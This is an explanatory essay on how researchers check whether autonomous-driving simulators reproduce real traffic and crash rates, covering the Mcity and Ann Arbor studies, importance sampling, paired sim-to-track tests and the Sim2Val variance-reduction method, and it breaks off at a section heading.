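Researchers check whether simulated drivers behave like the drivers of a real place by comparing statistics for the two groups. They compare how often cars travel at each speed, how much space drivers leave and when they give way. They then compare how often cars nearly collide, how often they collide and what kinds of collisions occur.

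A simulation needs to match the spread of real driving behaviour as well as the average, because crashes come from the extremes. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an ADS following a human driver. If the simulated human's driving varies too little, very short gaps become too rare and the simulation underestimates the crash rate. If real gaps follow a normal curve with an average of 30 metres and a standard deviation of 8 metres, about 1.35 in 1,000 are shorter than 6 metres. A simulator with the right average but a standard deviation of 7 metres, which is 12% too small, produces only 0.3 in 1,000 and so misses 78% of these dangerous gaps.

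Small errors also build up, because each simulated movement affects the next. Yan and colleagues used about 8,200 hours of recorded highway driving to estimate how often drivers accelerated, braked or changed lanes in each situation. They expected errors in these frequencies to push the simulated traffic away from reality over time, so they adjusted the frequencies to bring its long-run distribution back to the recorded one.

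### The Ann Arbor roundabout

The same University of Michigan group then modeled a much harder place, a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor with the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan, in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023). Roadside sensors tracked vehicles in the roundabout 2.5 times a second.

The researchers trained a neural network on these tracks. It takes the last two seconds of every vehicle's movement and predicts a range of likely next positions for each one. The simulator picks a position at random from each range, moves the vehicles and repeats the process every 0.4 seconds. New cars arrive at random, at a rate based on the recordings.

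On its own, this network produced far too many crashes because its training data contained few dangerous moments. The simulator therefore checks whether the predicted positions would make two cars collide. If they would, it either lets the crash happen, with a probability that depends on the type of crash, or uses a second network to move the cars apart.

Yan and colleagues compared 100 hours of this simulated traffic with the recordings. For yielding, they took every car that slowed below 5 mph at an entrance and measured the distance and speed of the nearest car it was giving way to. For near-misses, they used post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it. They also analysed all gaps under 10 metres separately.

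They measured the difference between each pair of distributions with the Hellinger distance:

*D* = √(½ Σ(√*P*(*x*) − √*Q*(*x*))²)

*P*(*x*) is the share of real observations in category *x*, and *Q*(*x*) is the simulated share. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. It can be low even when the simulation has a serious error. With only two categories, "dangerous" and "safe", the distance is just 0.02 if 1% of real gaps are dangerously short but only 0.5% of simulated ones are. Comparing near-misses separately reduces this problem.

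The simulated speeds, gaps and yielding were all close to the recorded ones, and closer than those from SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator based on hand-written rules. Over about 15,000 simulated hours, the simulated traffic had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 in the real roundabout. Crash types and severity were also similar to those in police reports from 2016 to 2020.

The agreement on crash rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers adjusted the model to produce it. They started with a guess at the probability of letting a crash happen, ran the simulation and applied this rule:

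new probability = old probability × real crash rate ÷ simulated crash rate

If the first guess at the probability gave 2.42 crashes per 10,000 km, twice the real rate of 1.21, the researchers would halve the probability and run the simulation again. They repeated this until the simulated and real rates were close enough, then adjusted the probability for each type of crash to match the real mix. The close match between the final simulated rate of 1.25 and the real rate therefore shows only that the adjustment worked.

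The near-misses and crash severity are better evidence because this adjustment did not target either. But the mix of crash types partly determines severity, and the network learned to drive from traffic at the same roundabout. The researchers also modeled a roundabout in Germany, but they trained that version on German recordings and checked only ordinary driving. Neither test shows how the simulated Ann Arbor drivers would behave at a junction they had not been trained on.

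Yan and colleagues also tested their method on a small road network with a roundabout and a four-way stop. They had no recordings of such a network, so they used traffic simulated in SUMO as the "real" data. The good match shows that their method can reproduce another simulator's traffic across two connected junctions, but it provides little evidence about real streets.

### The Mcity crash rate

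In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Liu, Yan and colleagues built a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's closed test track for self-driving cars, with a 1,000-foot main road, six intersections with traffic lights and three roundabouts. They wanted a test that an outside body could apply to any company's ADS without seeing its code.

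The simulated drivers follow standard rules for keeping their distance and changing lanes. Engineers designed those rules for traffic without crashes, so Liu and colleagues added a model of human error. At each step, every driver has some chance of not noticing a nearby vehicle, traffic light or sign for a certain time. Usually nothing happens, but occasionally the driver runs a red light or cuts in front of someone.

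With these errors, the simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. The types and locations of the crashes were also close to those in Ann Arbor. In their description of the simulation settings, Liu and colleagues say they calibrated the error probabilities on Michigan crash data from the same years to make the crash rate, types and locations agree with the records. The match is therefore a result of calibration and does not validate the simulation, although they present it as "confirming the fidelity" of the traffic.

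Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, explain the adjustment in more detail. They first estimate how much each kind of error contributes to each type of crash. They then multiply the probability of each error by a factor between 0.5 and 2, choosing the factors that bring the simulated crashes closest to the real ones:

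simulated rate of crash type *k* = Σ *Aₖᵢ* × *Iᵢ*

*Aₖᵢ* is the contribution of error *i* to crash type *k*, and *Iᵢ* is the factor for that error. Suppose drivers who overlook the car ahead cause 1.0 rear-end crashes and 0.2 side-on crashes per million miles, and drivers who overlook red lights cause 0.8 side-on crashes. The real rates are 1.2 rear-end crashes and 1.6 side-on crashes. Multiplying the first error by 1.2 gives the right number of rear-end crashes and raises its side-on crashes to 0.24. Multiplying the second by 1.7 raises its side-on crashes to 1.36, for a total of 1.6. In practice, doubling an error does not exactly double the crashes, so the researchers run the simulation again and repeat the calculation.

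Different driver errors can produce the same crash totals. Frequent short lapses and rare long ones might cause equally many rear-end crashes among human drivers, but they could have quite different effects on an ADS that often slows down when the driver behind doesn't expect it. The totals can't show which version is right. The adjustment also covers only traffic in which everyone is human, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that people may drive differently around a self-driving car.

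The target rate is also a poor match for the roads. Mcity has no public traffic and so no crash record. Liu and colleagues took the crash rate from all of Michigan but the crash types and locations from Ann Arbor. A statewide rate includes many miles of freeway and quiet road, whereas the Mcity route is mostly junctions. The rate for the real Ann Arbor roundabout, converted to the same units, is about 195 crashes per million miles, or 65 times the Michigan average. That roundabout is an extreme case, but it suggests that human drivers on a real version of the Mcity route would crash much more often than 3 times per million miles.

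Liu and colleagues could have held back some of the Michigan records for validation, or used records from another city. They report traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights, which were not part of the crash adjustment, but they had no real data to compare these with.

### Making rare crashes common

Testing an ADS in simulation would be slow even with a perfect copy of human traffic, because at 3 crashes per million miles, nearly all the driving would be uneventful. Liu and colleagues use importance sampling, a statistical method that makes dangerous events more frequent and then gives each one less weight in the total.

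Suppose another driver runs a red light in front of the ADS once in 100,000 laps, and the ADS crashes in 30% of those cases. The true rate is 3 crashes per million laps. In an ordinary simulation, the testers would need about 10 million laps to see 30 crashes. Instead, they make the driver run the light in 1 lap out of 10. In 1,000 laps, the driver runs the light about 100 times and the ADS crashes about 30 times. Red-light running is now 10,000 times too common, so each crash counts as 1/10,000 of a crash:

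estimated rate = 30 × (1 ÷ 10,000) ÷ 1,000 = 3 per million laps

The testers get the same answer with one ten-thousandth of the driving. In general, the weight is *W* = *P* ÷ *q*, where *P* is the probability of the event in the normal simulated traffic and *q* is its probability in the more dangerous version. If a lap involves several altered decisions, the simulator multiplies their weights together.

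At Mcity, the simulator estimates at every step how likely each nearby driver is to make a dangerous move, and how likely that move is to cause a crash with the ADS. It then makes the most threatening driver up to 3,000 times more likely to make the dangerous move. The probability of that move can't exceed 10% if the potential crash is at an intersection or 1% if it is elsewhere, so that the many possible crashes at intersections don't leave too few of other kinds. All the other drivers behave normally.

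This method is unbiased, meaning its estimates would be right on average over many repeated tests. Feng, Yan and colleagues checked it in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021) by testing two driving systems on a simulated highway with and without the extra danger. The method gave equally accurate results with several orders of magnitude less testing.

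But both sides of that comparison were simulations. The weights correct only for the danger that the testers added, so any errors in the original traffic remain. If real drivers run the red light once in 50,000 laps, the true rate in the example is 6 crashes per million laps, but the test still gives 3. Running more laps would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 6. If the simulated drivers never do something that real drivers do, such as driving on the wrong side of the road, no weight can make up for the omission.

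The method also requires guessing which moves are dangerous before the ADS responds to them, and Liu and colleagues base that guess on a model of a human driver. An ADS with an unusual weakness might crash in situations a human would handle easily. The simulator would not make those situations more common, so a test of a few thousand laps could miss them, or include one by luck and give it a very large weight.

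### The Autoware test

Liu and colleagues used this traffic to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system. It drove about 3,500 laps of one route through the simulated Mcity. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, which Liu and colleagues describe as about 1,000 times the human rate.

That comparison is between a crashed-vehicle rate for Autoware and a crash rate for human drivers. At the national average of 1.78 vehicles per crash, the human crashed-vehicle rate would be about 5.3 per million miles, and Autoware's would be about 560 times as high. The simulator also counts contacts below 5 mph, many of which would never appear in police records.

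Autoware's crash rate might be too low for other reasons. The researchers bypassed its perception software and gave it the exact position of every object, which ruled out crashes caused by failing to detect something. They also left out laps in which it got stuck, although a car that stops for no reason can cause a crash. The route had a 30 mph limit, and the tests assumed daylight and good weather.

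None of these problems changes the conclusion about Autoware. Even if the simulator exaggerated Autoware's crash rate tenfold, Autoware would still crash more than 50 times as often as human drivers. An ADS with a crash rate close to that of human drivers would be much harder to judge, because a twofold error in the simulated traffic could determine whether it looked safer or more dangerous than they are.

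The test was also good at finding specific faults, which does not require an accurate crash rate. In one small roundabout, Autoware tried to steer around a car that had edged into its path, and then froze. Its developers fixed the problem after the researchers reported it. Autoware also failed to slow for aggressive drivers when it had the right of way. It once stopped in the middle of an intersection for a car facing a red light, because its prediction software did not account for traffic lights.

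Liu and colleagues also gave Autoware a pass-or-fail test of 14 set situations, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping into the road. Each situation has dozens of versions with different speeds and distances. Recordings of real drivers determine how difficult each version is. Autoware passes only if it never collides.

Autoware passed 6 of the 14 situations in the 2025 paper. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), published in October, also reports six passes, but not the same six, and four of the 14 results changed. In 2025, Autoware collided in 14 of 46 cut-in cases and completed all 53 unprotected left turns. In 2026, it avoided every collision in 36 cut-in cases but failed the left turn, with collisions in 2.6% of runs. The researchers had changed the number of cases for some situations,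 and a single difficult case is enough to turn a pass into a fail.

Some failures were clear in both versions. When a pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk, Autoware collided in 79% of cases. In one collision, the pedestrian was nearly 15 metres away at the start, but Autoware braked late and too gently. When another car entered a roundabout in front of it, Autoware usually reacted within 1.5 seconds but barely slowed down, a fault that reaction time alone would not have revealed.

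The 2026 version claims 95% confidence that an ADS can handle the situations it passes. This confidence depends on an assumption that an ADS that passes one case will also pass similar ones, over a wider range if the case is easy. It does not come from repeated trials, as statistical confidence usually does. Autoware's freeze in the roundabout is a reason to doubt the assumption, because it happened only when the two cars were in a particular position relative to each other.

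The researchers also took two real cars to the Mcity track. A Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving faced a dummy car turning left across its path and a dummy child crossing the road. Both dummies stood on low robotic platforms that a car can drive over safely. The Tesla used its own cameras and software and stopped in time in all ten cases. Ten successes are weak evidence of reliability, since a system that failed a quarter of such cases would still have about a 6% chance of passing all ten.

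The other car, a Lincoln running Autoware, drove around the real track while the computer added virtual traffic, so it could "crash" without hitting anything. It had several kinds of crash, including one with a virtual car that ran a red light. Liu and colleagues call these results consistent with the simulation, but they give no crash rate for the track. The other drivers were still simulated, and the researchers again bypassed the perception software, so the test added a real vehicle's steering and brakes without showing whether the simulated drivers were realistic. The researchers also did not put the same car through the same situation on the track and in simulation, as they would in a paired test.

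### Synthetic collisions and California's crash reports

Many simulations search for situations in which the ADS crashes, rather than trying to reproduce normal traffic. *Synthetic versus real* (Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, 2025) compared DeepScenario, a collection of such situations, with the crash reports that California requires from companies testing self-driving cars.

DeepScenario's developers ran Apollo, a self-driving system, on four simulated roads in San Francisco. Their program varied the traffic and weather to bring the car close to a collision. Song and colleagues found 1,049 usable collisions in the results. For comparison, they started with 603 California crash reports, dropped the oldest because they were hard to read, and removed cases in which a person was driving, leaving 282.

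It was raining in 49% of the simulated collisions but only 5% of the real ones. DeepScenario used rain and sunshine about equally, so the 49% reflects its settings and isn't evidence of how dangerous rain is.

Weather could also affect the types of crash, so a fairer comparison would give both sets the same amount of rain. The last column below does this by reweighting the published figures:

| Type of collision | California reports | DeepScenario | DeepScenario with California's share of rain |
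|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 63% | 41% | 43% |
| Sideswipe | 17% | 35% | 35% |
| Broadside | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Pedestrian | 0.4% | 10% | 9% |

The correction makes almost no difference. DeepScenario still has too few rear-end collisions and far too many with pedestrians, so the mismatch must have another cause. The simulated pedestrians may have behaved unrealistically, Apollo may be worse at avoiding pedestrians than the cars in California, or the search might have favoured such collisions. Song and colleagues could not separate these explanations because the two sets involve different driving systems and operating conditions. The California reports contain only one pedestrian collision, but even a few more would not eliminate the difference.

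Song and colleagues also described each collision by its weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and collision type. DeepScenario contained only 24 combinations of these, 17 of which also appeared among the 40 in the California reports. The other seven were close to real ones. The researchers conclude that the individual scenarios are realistic in this sense, even though their frequencies are wrong.

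Five labels describe a crash only very roughly. Two rear-end collisions in dry weather and daylight would count as identical even if the ADS hit another car at 40 mph in one and a driver bumped into the ADS vehicle at a red light in the other. DeepScenario's lead developer told the researchers that the simulator, which its maker has since discontinued, sometimes threw cars into the air after a collision, and the five labels would not show this either.

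DeepScenario can still be useful to a developer looking for faults, who may want far more rain and pedestrians than a normal day in San Francisco provides. But its results can't give a crash rate, because DeepScenario has no weights like Mcity's to convert them back to ordinary driving.

### Short clips and whole journeys

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition that began in 2023, ranks traffic models by their realism. Each model receives about one second of recorded traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The organisers use these versions to estimate how likely the real continuation was on features such as speed, distance to other road users and position on the road, then combine the results into one realism score. A model scores badly if it always predicts the same cautious driving when real drivers vary.

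A high score is good evidence about ordinary driving over a few seconds, but very weak evidence about how often the simulated drivers crash. A car travelling at 30 mph covers a fifteenth of a mile in eight seconds, so at Michigan's rate of 3 crashes per million miles, about one in 5 million such clips would include a crash. Two models could have nearly the same score even if one produced ten times as many crashes, provided crashes were rare in both. Eight seconds is also too short to reveal the slow build-up of errors that Yan and colleagues tried to correct. The recordings also can't show how people would have reacted if the self-driving car had done something else.

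Waymo's *Simulation City* describes simulations of much longer drives, such as complete 20-minute taxi trips and 11-hour truck journeys. It says they are based on more than 20 million miles of autonomous driving, national crash data and recordings of human drivers. The simulator can add raindrops to the sensors and vary how other people drive. In Waymo's example, a car follows the taxi too closely as the taxi approaches an intersection. The car's driver usually brakes in time, but in some versions the driver is distracted and doesn't. Waymo says that as it simulates more versions, the range of outcomes converges with the real-world range.

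This is the right kind of comparison, but Waymo gives no figures for it, so outsiders can't tell how close the match is or whether Waymo had already used the same data to adjust the simulated drivers.

Waymo also says it can simulate a city where its cars have never driven autonomously, by loading a map and using driving data from elsewhere to estimate how people there might behave. This would be very useful before a launch, when there are no local crashes to compare with. But errors would also be hardest to notice then, because a simulator can place every street correctly and still have people drive as they do in another city. Waymo could check this by having human drivers take its cars through the new city to record speeds, gaps and yielding, then comparing these with the simulation before adjusting it.

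## The same situation driven in simulation and in reality

In a paired test, engineers run the same software through the same situation in simulation and in a real vehicle, then compare the paths driven and whether the software passed each time. This comparison was missing at Mcity.

### A hesitating pedestrian

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran an early paired test at GoMentum Station, a closed test site in Concord, California. They scanned and photographed part of the site and rebuilt it in a simulator. Their test vehicle was a Lincoln running the Apollo driving software. In every run, the car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated partway and then walked on.

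The researchers varied how long the pedestrian waited before setting off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they stood still. They simulated 1,294 combinations and counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car, which is 2.1 metres behind the front bumper, came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. About 2% of the runs were unsafe.

They then repeated seven combinations on the track, using a dummy on a motorised platform. Two had been unsafe in simulation, three had been safe but close to unsafe combinations, and two had been comfortably safe. The 23 track runs came out like this:

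| Result in simulation | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 5 | 3 |
| Safe | 1 | 14 |

On the track, 62.5% of the runs that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe. In one of the five unsafe runs, the car braked, crept forward while the dummy hesitated, and hit it. The simulator was useful for finding such cases because trying all 1,294 combinations on the track, at 10 to 15 minutes a run, would have taken more than 200 hours.

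The percentages are very rough. Even if the eight runs in the top row were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 62.5% would be about 24% to 91%, and the eight runs were repeats of only two combinations.

They would also be a poor basis for estimating how often the car fails. If they applied to all 1,294 combinations, 16 of the roughly 26 that were unsafe in simulation would be unsafe on the track, but so would 6.7% of the other 1,268, or about 85. The failure rate on the track would be nearly 8%, four times the simulated rate. This is probably too high, because 10 of the 15 runs that were safe in simulation, including the one that was unsafe on the track, used combinations that the researchers had picked for being close to failure. But when nearly every case passes in simulation, the simulator can miss more failures than it predicts correctly, even if only a small share of the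 passes are wrong.

The distances varied more than the verdicts. One combination left 5.9 metres between the car and the pedestrian in simulation but only 1.9 metres in one track run. For another, the distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres across five track runs, so a single real drive is not a reliable standard either. Some of this variation arose because an operator started the pedestrian dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

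To remove that source of error, Fremont and colleagues simulated each of four track runs five more times, using the actual timings from the track. They measured the largest deviation between two paths, counting a metre and a second as equal units. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 units, and the five simulations of the same run differed from one another by 1 to 4. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation among simulations must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope.

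The researchers replayed the data from the six unsafe track runs to find the causes. In four, Apollo kept switching between waiting for the pedestrian and going ahead. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, it failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. A simulator that gives the driving software a perfect list of nearby objects could not have reproduced that failure. It might still have produced an unsafe run for a different reason, and the simulation and track verdicts would then have matched.

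### Waabi's realism score

Statistics from simulation and real driving can also match for different reasons. *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025), an article for the self-driving truck company Waabi, gives the example of hard braking. An ADS might brake hard as often in simulation as on the road, but do so in simulation because it falsely detects pedestrians in crowded scenes, and on the road because it mistakes pieces of shredded tyre for obstacles. The distributions would match, but engineers who relied on the simulator would fix the wrong fault.

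Urtasun therefore argues for comparing individual drives. Waabi's simulator, Waabi World, uses neural reconstruction, in which a neural network learns the shape and appearance of a scene from recordings and can then render it from new positions. Waabi rebuilds a real drive this way and uses the recording to start the simulation. The same release of the driving software then takes over for what is typically tens of seconds, while the other road users react to it. Waabi compares the resulting path with the one the real truck took:

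realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Waabi World scored 99.7%. The article shows five of the paired drives, with scores from 99.0% to 99.8%. In these drives, the truck makes room for a vehicle on the shoulder, takes an exit, lets other vehicles merge and overtakes a slow truck.

Urtasun calls the result "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator reproduces real driving, but that claim is much too strong. The article does not say how many drives Waabi compared or what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the distance travelled, a 0.3% error could be serious. A truck at 65 mph covers about 580 metres in 20 seconds, and 0.3% of that is 1.7 metres, nearly half the width of a lane.

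An average can also hide a poor match on the drives that matter most. If 99 simulated drives matched perfectly and one scored 70%, the average would be 99.7%. A truck on a highway mostly follows its lane, so even a crude simulator might score well. Waabi could show how hard the test is by publishing a simplified simulator's score on the same drives.

The basic argument for paired tests is still sound, and Waabi's version tests the whole chain from rendered sensor data to steering.

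### Combining real drives with extra simulations

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses paired tests for a different purpose. In this method, developed mainly at NVIDIA, the pairs show how closely the simulator's results rise and fall with the real ones. Inexpensive extra simulations then make the estimate of real performance more precise. This can work even if the simulator's results are inaccurate, as long as they rise and fall with the real ones.

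Suppose a developer wants to know how often its car brakes hard in one city. In 500 real drives, the car brakes hard 4.0 times per 100 miles. Engineers re-run the same 500 drives in simulation and get 5.0. They also simulate 5,000 other drives in the city and get 4.8.

The simulated car brakes too often, but this affects both simulated figures about equally. The difference between them is the useful part. It suggests that the 500 paired drives were slightly harder than the city's typical drives, so the real average of 4.0 is probably a little high. The method lowers it by the simulated difference, multiplied by a factor *β*:

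estimate = real average − *β* × (simulated average for the pairs − simulated average for the extra drives)

If *β* is 0.8, the estimate is 4.0 − 0.8 × (5.0 − 4.8) = 3.84 times per 100 miles. The simulated result here is what statisticians call a control variate.

To choose *β*, let *F* be the real result of a drive, *G* the simulated result, *n* the number of pairs and *k* the number of extra simulations. For any *β*, the variance of the estimate is:

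variance = Var(*F* − *βG*) ÷ *n* + *β*²Var(*G*) ÷ *k*

The first term is the uncertainty from the pairs and the second is the uncertainty from the extra simulations. The value of *β* that makes the total smallest is:

*β* = [*k* ÷ (*k* + *n*)] × Cov(*G*, *F*) ÷ Var(*G*)

This is the slope of a line fitted through the paired results, reduced slightly because the extra simulations are themselves only a sample. With this *β*, the variance becomes:

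variance = [Var(*F*) ÷ *n*] × [1 − *ρ*² × *k* ÷ (*k* + *n*)]

Var(*F*) ÷ *n* is the variance from the real drives alone, and *ρ* is the correlation between real and simulated results. The same formula can be rearranged to make its meaning clearer:

variance = Var(*F*) × [(1 − *ρ*²) ÷ *n* + *ρ*² ÷ (*n* + *k*)]

Real and simulated drives both help to average out the variation that the simulator can predict, but only real drives help to average out the rest.

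With the 500 pairs and 5,000 extra simulations, the fraction *k* ÷ (*k* + *n*) is 0.909. The squared correlation is 0.568, so the variance falls to 1 − 0.909 × 0.568, or about 48% of what the real drives alone would give. This makes the confidence interval about 30% narrower. Without simulation, the developer would need about 1,030 real drives for the same precision.

More simulation would reduce the variance only slightly further, to 44% of the original with 50,000 extra simulations and 43% with an unlimited number. The best ratio of extra simulations to pairs depends on cost. If a real drive costs 100 times as much as a simulated one, the formula in *Sim2Val* gives a ratio of about ten at this correlation, as in the example.

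Luo and colleagues got the measured value of 0.568 by using four open-loop metrics to predict an overall closed-loop score at intersections in nuPlan. Both the metrics and the score came from simulation, not from driving on real roads.

### The on-road experiment

Luo and colleagues also tested the method on real drives. They took recordings of a car driven by an end-to-end system, in which a neural network turns sensor data directly into driving decisions, and rebuilt each situation in a neural-reconstruction simulator. Each simulation replayed two seconds of the recording and then let the driving system control the car for eight seconds. The researchers measured the distance to the nearest vehicle and how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane:

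| Situation and measure | Pairs | Extra simulations | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections, nearest vehicle | 138 | 781 | 82.9% |
| Intersections, lane position | 138 | 781 | 81.7% |
| Curves, nearest vehicle | 75 | 423 | 69.5% |
| Curves, lane position | 75 | 423 | 74.3% |

(The variances printed for the last row imply a reduction of 92%. Even a perfect correlation should give only about 85% with that many simulations, so one of the variances is probably a misprint.)

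These gains are large. For the nearest vehicle at intersections, the researchers would have needed 807 real drives to get the same precision they got from 138 pairs and the extra simulations.

The correlation behind that result was 0.995, but over eight seconds, much of the agreement may come from the shared starting point rather than the simulator's accuracy. Both runs of a pair start from the same scene, and the distance to the nearest vehicle depends heavily on how crowded that scene is. A car in a queue, for example, will be close to other vehicles in both runs.

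All the drives also used the same driving policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the better of two systems would also score better in the simulator, which a developer comparing software versions needs to know. Waabi's published score doesn't show this either. To find out whether scores from neural-reconstruction simulators predict real driving, researchers would have to run several systems through the same situations in simulation and in reality, then compare the rankings.

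The method also can't estimate a crash rate from a small number of real drives. At Waymo's rate of about 0.29 airbag crashes per million miles, 500 real drives would almost certainly include none. Every value of *F* would then be zero, so its covariance with the simulated results would be zero, and so would *β*. The method would estimate zero crashes however many the simulator produced. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that an average can miss rare but dangerous behaviour and that their method is only one part of a safety assessment.

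If the simulator is poor, the method gives it little weight. When the researchers applied the method to a four-legged robot, the correlation between real and simulated errors was only 0.07, and the variance fell by less than 1%. They then trained a small neural network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the speeds the robot was told to reach, which raised the correlation to 0.62. The training used 50 of the 200 pairs, but the final variance was still about 6% lower than with real tests alone.

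### Extra simulations from other places

A weak correlation makes the extra simulations less useful but doesn't bias the estimate. The method assumes that the real drives and the extra simulations come from the same mix of roads, traffic, weather and other conditions, and the estimate will be biased if they don't.

Let *μ* be the true average for the real drives' mix of conditions, and *θ* the average that the simulator would give for that mix. If the extra simulations come from a different mix, their average is *θ*′. Replacing each average in the estimator with its expected value gives:

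expected estimate = *μ* − *β*(*θ* − *θ*′)

bias = *β*(*θ*′ − *θ*)

If the mixes are the same, *θ*′ equals *θ* and the bias is zero, however inaccurate the simulator is. (Using the same pairs to estimate *β* adds a very small bias of its own, which the developer can avoid by estimating *β* from separate data.)

Suppose the 500 drives in the first city were typical, so the true rate of hard-braking events per 100 miles is 4.0 in reality and 5.0 in simulation. The developer takes the 5,000 extra simulations from the quiet suburbs of another city, where the simulated rate is 3.0. With *β* still at 0.8, the bias is 0.8 × (3.0 − 5.0) = −1.6. The estimate for the first city is then 2.4, or 40% too low.

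The confidence interval does not reflect this. If the results of individual drives have a standard deviation of 10, the variance formula gives a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 3.0, which excludes the true rate. The real drives alone would give a wider interval, 3.1 to 4.9, which includes it.

A partial mismatch causes a proportionally smaller bias. If only a tenth of the extra simulations came from the suburbs, the estimate would be 0.16 too low. Mixing freeway simulations with real drives on city streets would also bias the estimate. So would choosing the most interesting recordings to simulate, a common practice that Luo and colleagues mention as a limitation. Those situations are harder than average, so they would usually make the ADS look worse than it is.

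The developer can correct for differences in roads and locations by reweighting the extra simulations to match the mix in the real drives, as is done with human crash rates. This works only if the simulations include every condition in which the car really drove, and it doesn't correct for differences the developer hasn't recorded.

Comparing the two simulated averages is useful because a large difference suggests that the extra drives come from a different mix, though chance alone will make the averages differ a little. In the on-road experiment, the extra simulations changed the estimated distance to the nearest vehicle from 10.6 to 9.6 at intersections and from 10.8 to 11.9 on curves. Each change is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. With so few pairs, a moderate mismatch could go unnoticed.

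The 2.4 is a good forecast for the second city only if a drop of 2.0 in the simulated rate between the cities means a drop of 1.6 on the road. But *β* comes from differences among drives within the first city. If drivers in the second city follow more closely or give way less often, and the simulator doesn't reproduce this, the relationship will be different there. Only real drives in the second city can test the forecast.

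### How researchers check their claims

In their 2026 review of 235 studies of the reality gap, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 132 (56%) made some direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality. This doesn't mean that they ran an ADS both ways, because the comparison might be between real and simulated camera images. The researchers also counted what the studies measured, and many measured more than one thing:

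| What the study measured | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or object detection | 107 |
| The ADS's path, speed or other behaviour | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration or steering | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions or near misses | 34 |

Only eight studies reported whether the ADS passed or failed, or how often it disengaged. Of the 235 studies, 50 ran physical experiments with a vehicle or other hardware and used a reference for comparison that had real surroundings, sensing and vehicle control. Another 16 had no substantive evaluation, and 15 of those proposed a way to reduce the reality gap. Outsiders would struggle to repeat most of the work, since 80% of the studies did not report releasing any code, data or other material.

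Improving one of these measures doesn't necessarily improve the verdict. More realistic images may not change the car's behaviour, but a small timing error can decide whether it crashes. A car at 30 mph travels about 1.3 metres in a tenth of a second. If it stops one metre short of a pedestrian in simulation, but the real computer starts braking a tenth of a second later, the real car will hit the pedestrian. Only three of the 235 studies reported all four kinds of measurement in the table, and even those three did not necessarily trace an error in the sensor data through to the final result.

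Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend that researchers publish complete pass-or-fail tables for paired tests and separate routine situations from those near the pass-fail boundary. In the GoMentum tests, for example, all five track runs of comfortably safe combinations were safe, but one of the ten near the boundary was not. Reporting only the overall figure of 93.3% would hide this difference, though five runs are too few to show that comfortable passes are reliable.

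Paired results can also go out of date. A new version of the driving software may react to flaws in the simulated images that did not affect the old version, and an update to the simulator may make it more accurate in some situations and less accurate in others. Repeating every physical test after each change would remove much of the benefit of simulation. The researchers therefore want methods to identify which earlier results still apply, so that only the rest need new paired tests.

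### Simulators that disagree

According to studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues cite, simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system, and those results can also differ from reality. Whether a system passes a simulated test therefore depends partly on which simulator is used.

Some researchers use several simulators at once. The digital siblings approach combines their predictions, while MultiSim searches for failures across them. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that agreement between simulators does not show that they match real-world driving.

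The value of a second simulator depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two simulators misses 20% of the failures that would occur on the road. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same failure only 4% of the time. If they share the same inaccurate model of how pedestrians move, they may miss exactly the same 20%, and the second simulator will make developers more confident without catching any more failures. Developers need some physical tests to tell which is the case.

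Two simulations of the same scene can also differ depending on which cameras recorded it. A car's own cameras can't see road users hidden behind other vehicles, so a scene rebuilt from its recordings may leave them out. *DriveE2E* rebuilt 800 scenes at 15 Beijing intersections from cameras mounted high above the road, which see much more. It then removed the road users that the test car's cameras could not have seen and ran four driving systems again. On a 100-point driving score, one system rose from 62.3 to 65.9, two rose by less than a point and one fell by about two points. The effect is small, but it suggests that scenes rebuilt from a single car's recordings may be slightly too easy, particularly for a system that leaves the recorded path and meets a road user that the original car's cameras missed.

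Engineers can look for the source of such disagreements by changing one part of a simulation at a time. If replacing the sensor model changes the verdict and replacing the traffic model doesn't, the sensor model needs checking against real data first. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that modular simulators such as AlpaSim could support these experiments even for end-to-end driving systems, which have no separate detection and planning stages for engineers to inspect. The experiments would show which parts of the simulator affect the result, but engineers would still need physical tests to learn which version is right.

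### The same rain on paper

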